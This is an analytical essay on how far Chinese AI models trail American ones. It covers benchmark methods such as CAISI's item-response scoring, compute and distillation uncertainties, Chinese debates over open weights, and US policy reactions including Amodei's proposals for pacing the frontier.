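On the last six benchmarks V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 points. On the first three it trails by 35.

CAISI combines the scores with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability

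1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. The resulting gap in percentage scores depends on how hard the tasks are.

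| Chance that the weaker model solves a task | Chance for a model 460 points stronger | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

A benchmark gap of a few percent and a lag of eight months can describe the same two models. If both have nearly mastered a benchmark, the stronger one can score only slightly higher on it, however much better it is at harder work.

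The estimate of the lag in months comes from the release dates of earlier models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. The lag depends on how fast the leader improves as well as on the difference in ability. American models gained roughly 460 points in those eight months. If they had taken 16 months to gain as much, V4 Pro would have been 16 months behind with the same scores.

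Percentage gaps can also mislead when the zero on a rating scale is arbitrary. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported a gap of 2.7% on public leaderboards. Some leaderboards show people two anonymous answers, ask which they prefer, and rate the models on a scale like the one for chess players. If the best American model has 1,500 points and the best Chinese one has 1,460, the gap is 2.7%, and people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing people's preferences.

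Measurements that one organization makes the same way each time can still show a trend. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Chinese models were clearly catching up on the tests Bloomberg followed, but some of the narrowing could have come from American models approaching the maximum scores.

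### Newer models and other testers

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. The gap seemed to have shrunk by two months since V4 Pro. Yet GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, scoring 42% against 44%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

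A month later Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time, on 12. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks covered vision or agent work, and none covered hacking or biology.

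scaling01 then measured K3's lag with two public indexes and got very different answers. By the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was about a month and a half behind. That index uses weights that people chose by hand, with 58% on agent tasks and short coding problems. By the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark much as CAISI does, K3 was about five months behind. Early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also placed it below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

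CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested K3's hacking ability. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models produced full exploits for 20 of 41 software flaws, while the two Chinese models produced none.

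But averages can make the weaker model seem safer than it is. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If one in ten is its true success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no defenders, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run company.

AISI had already compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 narrower hacking tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

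The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates China's lag at 3 to 12 months in its report *Red Lines*, which appears in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That range includes nearly every estimate above. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the consensus in Silicon Valley is roughly six months. Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the better tests from the spring and summer, though the lag is longer on some difficult tasks and very small on competition mathematics.

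All these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. An official may care more about how long China will take to match what the United States has today. By extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This gap is longer than the earlier figures because Mythos Preview was a large jump. It is also less certain because it depends on Chinese progress continuing at its recent pace.

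### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It tested V4 Pro's hacking and abstract reasoning with only one benchmark each, so those two benchmarks carry 40% of the weight. In a simple average with CAISI's weights, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 20 points, and those two account for 72% of the gap. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only a sample of the puzzles. Someone who cared mainly about science could reasonably choose other weights and find a much smaller gap.

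Two of the benchmarks that count most against V4 Pro are not public. PortBench belongs to CAISI, and outsiders cannot check whether its tasks are fair or typical of programming work. But developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and inflate its scores. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were only two months old. The hidden tests make the eight-month figure harder to verify but probably more accurate. K3's poor results on FrontierMath and the British results on hacking support the same conclusion.

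Another objection is that no single number can describe a model's ability. The formula assumes that a model that is better at one kind of task is better at all of them, apart from random variation. Chinese models do not fit that assumption well. When CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 93% on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but it solved only 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%. The estimate of an eight-month lag therefore averages a lead in some subjects with a long lag in others.

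Small choices in the setup also affect scores. CAISI ran the models as agents in the same software with the same limits on how much text they could process, which could lower the scores of a model designed for different software. GLM-5.2's scores in mathematics were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. CAISI used the prompt, but a careless or hostile tester could have left it out. CAISI also switched off some safeguards on American models so that they would not refuse tasks. This is sensible for comparing national capabilities, but the American models that customers can buy are somewhat less useful for hacking than the versions CAISI tested.

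CAISI is also part of a department that promotes American AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's measurements deserve more trust than Lutnick's description of them. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also published findings that do not suit Lutnick's message, including that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive.

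### What outsiders cannot test

Every estimate in months compares the dates on which companies released their models. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one that came out six months earlier. If the American company had used its model internally for six weeks before releasing it, and the Chinese company released its model at once, the real gap is seven and a half months. If the Chinese company had waited four months, the real gap is three and a half. In general, it is

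public gap + American delay − Chinese delay.

Outsiders know about a few of the American delays, such as the six weeks for Mythos Preview, but very little about the Chinese ones. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which could add another month to the real gap. In July, scaling01 also guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained much stronger models than any they had released. But Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't tell how good they are.

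China's total compute is also unclear. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of American compute and was therefore two years behind. The arithmetic is plausible, because a country with a twentieth of its rival's compute needs two years to reach the rival's present level if compute grows about four and a half times a year. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has also said that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed. Both men run companies that need money and chips, so they have reason to stress the shortage.

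Two years is much longer than the four to eight months that tests suggest. Chinese laboratories may use their chips more efficiently, have more compute than Liang said, or learn a lot from American models. The tests may also overstate their models' abilities. There is some evidence for each explanation, but test scores cannot distinguish between them.

The 5% may leave out chips that Chinese laboratories use abroad. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at an AI conference in Shanghai in July said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the international leaders. Chinese laboratories still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they reached through partners outside China. A count of the chips inside China would miss that compute. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty, because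 Epoch AI's estimate of their number spans a wide range and they do not appear in either government's trade figures.

Copying is even harder to measure. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, or uses the stronger model to grade the answers of the one being trained. CNAS (2026) lists distillation, smuggled chips and foreign data centers among the ways Chinese developers build their models. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for their progress. An American company can see that suspicious accounts asked its model millions of questions, but not how a Chinese laboratory used the answers or how good the laboratory's model would have been without them.

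scaling01 looked for traces of distillation in the speed of progress. By one index, the leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. Copying could explain this. But following is also easier than leading, public benchmarks give a developer clear targets, and scaling01 had picked out the two fastest Chinese laboratories.

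The answer matters because the leader can act against copying. If Chinese laboratories depend on answers from American models, cutting off their access should widen the gap, and they will find it hard to overtake a model they are learning from. A crackdown will achieve little if they depend mostly on their own methods. Ahmed attributes the danger of a nine-month lag to several pressures, including export controls and a crackdown on distillation, so even if the lag reaches nine months, it won't be easy to tell which pressure caused it.

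### Kaplan's warning about guesses

American analysts make large mistakes even about American companies. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Better methods had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability.

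It is easy to see how outsiders could go wrong. A common rule of thumb is that training takes

6 × (parameters in use) × (units of text)

operations, where a unit of text is roughly a short word. scaling01 repeats a rumor that Mythos Preview has 10 trillion parameters. Suppose the rumor is true and the training text came to 30 trillion units. If the model used every parameter for every unit, training would have taken 1.8 × 10^27 operations. Many models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, however, and if the fraction was 5%, training would have taken 9 × 10^25. The estimates differ by a factor of 20, and the rumor itself could be wrong.

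Chinese open-weight models are easier to analyze than closed ones. Anyone can confirm from K3's published weights that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, though outsiders have to rely on the developer's report for the amount of training text. They would have to guess both numbers for a closed Chinese model, as they do for Claude.

Kaplan's figures also weaken the idea that satellites can reveal how advanced a rival is. By Parshall's figures, about 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in six months. A site with that many chips is slightly smaller than the sites Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can mostly find, so a final training run as large as those behind most Claude models of 2026 might escape notice. Hiding the whole research program would be harder, because a laboratory also needs compute for experiments to develop new methods, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most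 important resource for AI research.

An analyst who overestimates how much compute a good model needs will see a strong Chinese model and conclude that its developer must have smuggled many chips, or will look at China's known chips and conclude that it cannot build a strong model soon. Both mistakes come from underestimating how much better methods reduce the compute needed, and methods are the easiest thing for a laboratory to hide.

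### Military systems

CNAS acknowledges in *Red Lines* that public information cannot fully show how mature China's military AI is. It relies on benchmark scores, research on military purchasing and press reports. These sources suggest that the Chinese armed forces increasingly use models from Alibaba and DeepSeek for work such as analyzing intelligence.

Benchmark scores are a poor measure of a model's value to an army. Weapons often lack the power or hardware to run a large model, and they may need an answer faster than a distant data center can send one. Enemy jamming and damaged sensors cause more problems. Officers also have to fit the model into old software and decide when to trust it. CNAS considers these mostly problems of engineering and organization, which China could solve without improving its models. A Chinese military system could therefore become much more dangerous while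 the published gap stayed at six months.

Militaries can adopt commercial models without visible change. *Red Lines* cites reports that American forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran in 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A foreign analyst could have tested the public version of Claude for months without learning how American officers were using it.

### Signs that China is closing its models

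In the spring of 2026 some Chinese companies began withholding the weights of their better models. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only on its own cloud service, and that Z.ai did not release the weights of GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk thinks the companies needed the money. They have far less funding than American laboratories, and a company that gives away its model cannot charge everyone who uses it.

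Reuters reported in early July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* says the talks began in June and had produced no decision.

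At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed dividing AI technology into three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to register it with the government. More advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. The technology that matters most for national security would mostly stay closed. This was one scholar's proposal, but by late July the state broadcaster was explaining the same logic to ordinary readers on a commentary account it runs.

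On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would apply to sending abroad a model that contains restricted technology, but not to foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software query it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and exempted technology that was already public. Comments closed on November 15, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers as soon as the draft came out. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) explains that the draft, which is aimed partly at AI for hacking, would ban exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that finds software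 flaws.

### Why a clampdown may not come

Chinese companies kept releasing weights throughout these discussions. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule and about three weeks after the Reuters report. Alibaba resumed releasing the weights of its largest models with Qwen 3.8. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in October, while the draft controls were open for comment.

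In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster reads this as a tension that the government has not resolved. Laboratory leaders at the conference told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to close their models. Graylin offers three explanations: the leaders did not yet know about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the government intended something narrower. The October draft, with its special treatment for open-source exports, fits the third explanation best.

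Open weights also have practical advantages for a country short of chips. A company that publishes a model does not need enough compute to serve all its users, because they can run it themselves. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so the company had to make its models open to enter their market.

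Webster thinks Chinese officials may also feel they have time. If American models are six months ahead, any new danger will probably appear in the United States first, and Beijing can stop the next release before a Chinese model has the same ability.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights does little harm to China's security, because few people have the compute to use the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which does, already has better ones. This is a good argument for a state that is behind, but it gets weaker as the state catches up. If a Chinese model were better than any American one, releasing its weights would give the United States something it did not have. China may therefore keep publishing weights only while it is behind. If it suddenly stopped, observers might conclude that it had caught up, even if it had stopped for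 another reason.

The United States would learn less about Chinese models if companies stopped releasing the weights, even if they kept selling access abroad. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it rented, so Z.ai could not see the test questions or substitute a different model. With an API, the developer could do both, and could also block the testers' accounts. A model available only in China would be even harder to examine. If Beijing kept its most capable models at home and released only weaker ones, American tests could show the gap widening when it was actually shrinking.

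## How the United States has reacted to Chinese AI, shown and hidden

American officials can download many of China's best models but can only guess at its smuggled chips, unreleased systems and plans. They have reacted both to what China has shown and to what it may be hiding, but these reactions are hard to separate because each strong release has also raised questions about how its developer built it.

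### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and in mathematics it roughly matched the best model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and published a paper on how it trained the model. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had expected. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

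Much of the panic was about a figure DeepSeek had published a month earlier. In December it had released V3, the model it built R1 on, and reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that came to $5.6 million. Hardly anyone outside the industry paid attention until R1 made the company famous.

It is hard to find a major American policy that R1 caused, even though the model was a real advance. In written answers that the U.S. Congress (2025) published, Anthropic estimated that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that R1 showed Trump had been right to do so, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a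 plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, the day after R1 came out, which was too soon to be a response. Calls for tougher chip controls also predated R1. The Wall Street Journal op-ed *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) asked for them two weeks earlier.

The best candidate for a substantial U.S. reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model is an April 2025 rule that required a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. R1 probably strengthened the case for the rule, but officials had discussed restricting the H20 under Biden, and in July the government agreed to let sales resume. Several states and federal agencies also banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. They were clearly responding to the app's sudden popularity, and they gave up very little by banning it.

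### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 just before a large AI conference opened in Shanghai in July 2026. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that K3 soon ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two versions of Claude, and was much cheaper to use than the leading American models. Within about a week, Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Bessent warned that the United States could impose sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that K3 also shook financial markets and that Beijing called the threats "technological bullying".

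In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, surprising many in Washington. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow that he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

By most measures, K3 was more than "weeks" behind. One index put the gap at about five months, and government testers found K3 far behind in hacking. Moonshot made the testers' work easier by publishing the weights. If it had sold access only through its own service, the early impression that K3 was just weeks behind might have lasted longer.

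The threat to block Chinese models was also hard to carry out, because a government cannot recall a file that people have already copied. In November, two House committees found that American companies still widely used Chinese models.

| American measure | Date | Link to a release |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's AI order | January 20, 2025 | None; R1 came out the same day |
| License requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | R1 probably helped, but the idea was older |
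| White House memo on copying of American models | April 2026 | None to K3, which came out three months later |
| House investigation of Chinese models | April to November 2026 | Began before K3 |
| Threats of a ban and sanctions | July 2026 | Direct response to K3 |
| Rule on renting chips abroad | November 2026 | K3 may have added pressure |

### What officials suspect

The argument over DeepSeek's costs arose partly because people confused two numbers. The $5.6 million was the rental price of about 2,000 chips for a single eight-week training run. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and failed attempts, as DeepSeek had noted. SemiAnalysis estimated soon after R1 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund that owned it had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which would have cost more than a billion dollars. That is the price of the whole fleet, so both figures could be right.

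Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that people who had not followed the field saw a cheap Chinese model and missed the steady fall in costs that came before it. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell by three-quarters every year, a company could spend $6 million to match a model that cost $24 million the year before, without any secret or special talent. On this account, the public badly misread something DeepSeek had shown openly.

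DeepSeek may not have broken the chip rules. It said it had trained V3 on H800s, a weaker version of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and Anthropic, which wants stricter controls, told Congress that DeepSeek had probably bought them before then. The wider suspicion that chips are smuggled into China has better support, though estimates of the scale vary by more than a factor of five.

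Copying worries officials at least as much. An April 2026 White House memorandum accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to train on the answers of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). But Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW that much of K3's success came from the talent and resources Moonshot had put into it. Officials who believe China mainly copies may think less of its laboratories, but they have more reason to punish them.

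American attempts to keep AI away from foreigners can backfire. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide. Days later Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and its shares rose by as much as 48%. The government later lifted the restriction.

### The House report

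The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report in November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. The committees had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor why they used Chinese open-weight models. The companies said the models were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones.

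The committees therefore worry mainly about open-weight models, which China gives away. They compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They also fear misuse. A hacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

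But several of the report's findings concern things that people cannot learn by downloading the models. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, and that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. One annex covers Z.ai's ties to the part of the Chinese military responsible for cyber operations. Another is classified, so the public cannot judge how much of the committees' alarm is based on secret evidence.

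The chairmen also argue that nobody can now assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. They cite a Z.ai model that, according to an American developer, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That report came in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the example supports a lag of about five months in this skill, only one month shorter than the one they dispute. It is still a good reason for concern, because anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

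The committees recommend building a competitive American open-weight model, tracking which models companies run, and punishing illicit copying. More Chinese openness would help with the tracking, but it would also make the American model more urgent, since good free models draw American companies away from American suppliers.

### Calls for a national AGI program

Suspicion has the most influence on proposals for the American government to build or fund AGI. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party would start to take AGI seriously, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to stay ahead. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI its first recommendation.

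Neither proposal depended on a Chinese program that anyone had found. Aschenbrenner was forecasting what China would do, and the commission published little evidence that China was already doing it. Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has not moved to gather the country's compute in one place. A secret program could still exist, but a large one would need many chips in a country whose companies openly complain of a shortage, so the lack of any sign of one should count as evidence against it.

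Congress has not created the program the commission wanted. The closest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a national AGI project, arguing that it would provoke China. If so, the United States could start a project because it wrongly believes China has a secret one, and that could push China to start its own.

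### What the comparison cannot settle

The United States has reacted fastest to public releases, but suspicion has probably had more influence on lasting policy. It imposed its first broad controls on chip exports in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT and more than two years before R1, to limit what China might build later. These controls were only partly a reaction to secrecy, because China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

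There is no case in which China hid a model as strong as R1 or K3, so we cannot tell from these episodes whether hiding either one would have alarmed Washington less. If DeepSeek had kept R1 secret and nobody had found out, Nvidia's shares would not have fallen that Monday. If American spies had discovered it, officials might have reacted more strongly than they did to the public release, because they would also have wondered what else was hidden. But the public might never have heard about it, which would have removed much of the political pressure. Investors' fears are also a poor guide to officials' fears, because Nvidia's shareholders were worried about weak demand for chips, while officials were worried about strong Chinese AI.

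### Whether the race is really with China

American companies may be racing mainly against one another and citing China to justify the race. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money. This is plausible because a company can be much closer to its American rivals than to its Chinese ones. If it is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory, it would lose first place by pausing for two months, but it would still be ahead of China.

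Transformer gives many examples of companies citing competition with China to get what they wanted. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for a website that warned that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on AI policy mentions China more than 30 times, including in an argument for looser copyright rules. Anthropic and Nvidia both cite the need to beat China, Anthropic to argue for restricting chip sales and Nvidia to argue for allowing them.

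Claims about hidden Chinese programs are especially useful for seeking government money, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check them. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

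The warnings could still be true despite the self-interest behind them. Chinese models have come much closer to American ones on tests that lobbyists don't control, and they are now winning American customers. Some companies have also given up revenue for their position. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the company had stopped serving businesses anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, a policy that also makes copying harder.

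Officials with no AI products to sell have also worried about China. Transformer itself notes that Biden's senior advisers brought up China in every background conversation with reporters from the news outlet Axios. But officials and the industry overlap somewhat. Tarun Chhabra advised the Biden White House on technology before joining Anthropic, and some of Trump's AI officials came from investment firms with large stakes in the industry.

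The companies would probably race hard even if China had no AI industry. China has more effect on what they can get from Washington, such as weaker regulation, military contracts and faster permits for data centers. Greater Chinese openness might therefore do little to slow them, but it would make some of their claims easier to check.

Chinese engineers use much the same reasoning. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a September 2026 post that refusing to work on AI would be pointless because other companies would develop it anyway. He also wrote that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

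### How much a leader can slow down

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The essay proposes that each company give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that the United States try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as it can verify their compliance.

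Amodei argues that in the second step, democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his essay's warning that those projects could then "militarily dominate democracies". Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is about six months, slowing down alone cannot provide that much time.

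This helps explain why the essay also asks Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers. Suppose both countries now advance at the same pace, and the United States then drops to a fraction *v* of that pace while China drops to a larger fraction *c*. If the lead is *L* months, the time the United States gains before China draws level is

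*L* × (1 − *v*) / (*c* − *v*).

The table assumes that the United States goes at half speed.

| Actual American lead | Time gained if China keeps its pace | Time gained if controls slow China by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |

American officials do not know which row shows the actual lead. If they think the three leads are equally likely and want to be sure of staying ahead, they have to plan for the first row, even if the second is correct. In that case, uncertainty about Chinese AI would halve the time the world has for safety work.

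They also don't know whether controls slow China as much as Anthropic hopes. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. But according to Kaplan, better methods have recently improved models more than extra compute has, and methods are harder to restrict. On the other hand, if Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying American models, slower American progress would slow China too, and the United States could accept a longer delay than the table suggests.

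Some safety measures use up little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that the next round of proposed rules, including outside audits and checks on where chips are, might slow progress by another 1%, or less than four days a year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that the United States should seek an agreement with China without loosening export controls. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is a quarter of a six-month lead and half of a three-month one, so Anthropic could accept the delay without a precise estimate of China's position. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take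 reasonable precautions, and supports the three chip bills that Amodei endorses.

### What critics answered

The Trump administration was not persuaded. In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Four days before the first essay, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Amodei shared this fear, and gave it as the reason democracies should not slow down by more than their lead. Someone with the same fear could just as easily conclude that the United States should not slow down at all. Leavy (2026) takes that position in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

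Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. A country can have the best model and still be worse at making drones or using AI in factories, so a short lead on tests does not necessarily bring military domination. An overwhelming American lead could also be dangerous, because China might act before it lost the chance.

Beijing responded within two days. The foreign ministry called Amodei's essay fearmongering, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026). In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who objected that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and restrictions on its chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China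 framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had described it as a grave danger.

Leicht and Singer (2026) suggest in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China could reverse its refusal once its own companies see signs of catastrophic risk. Even then, each country would need to know that the other had slowed down. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But Singer says the science of verification is at an early stage. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the official dialogue with China to prepare for verification now.

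Amodei's demands also make verification harder for China to accept. Inspectors checking a Chinese slowdown would have to count chips, including any smuggled or rented abroad, and the United States could use the count to cut off the supply. China might agree if the United States promised not to use the count that way or sold China chips in return, but either concession would weaken the controls Amodei wants to keep. The incident hotline the second essay praises avoids this problem because neither government has to count its chips to use it.
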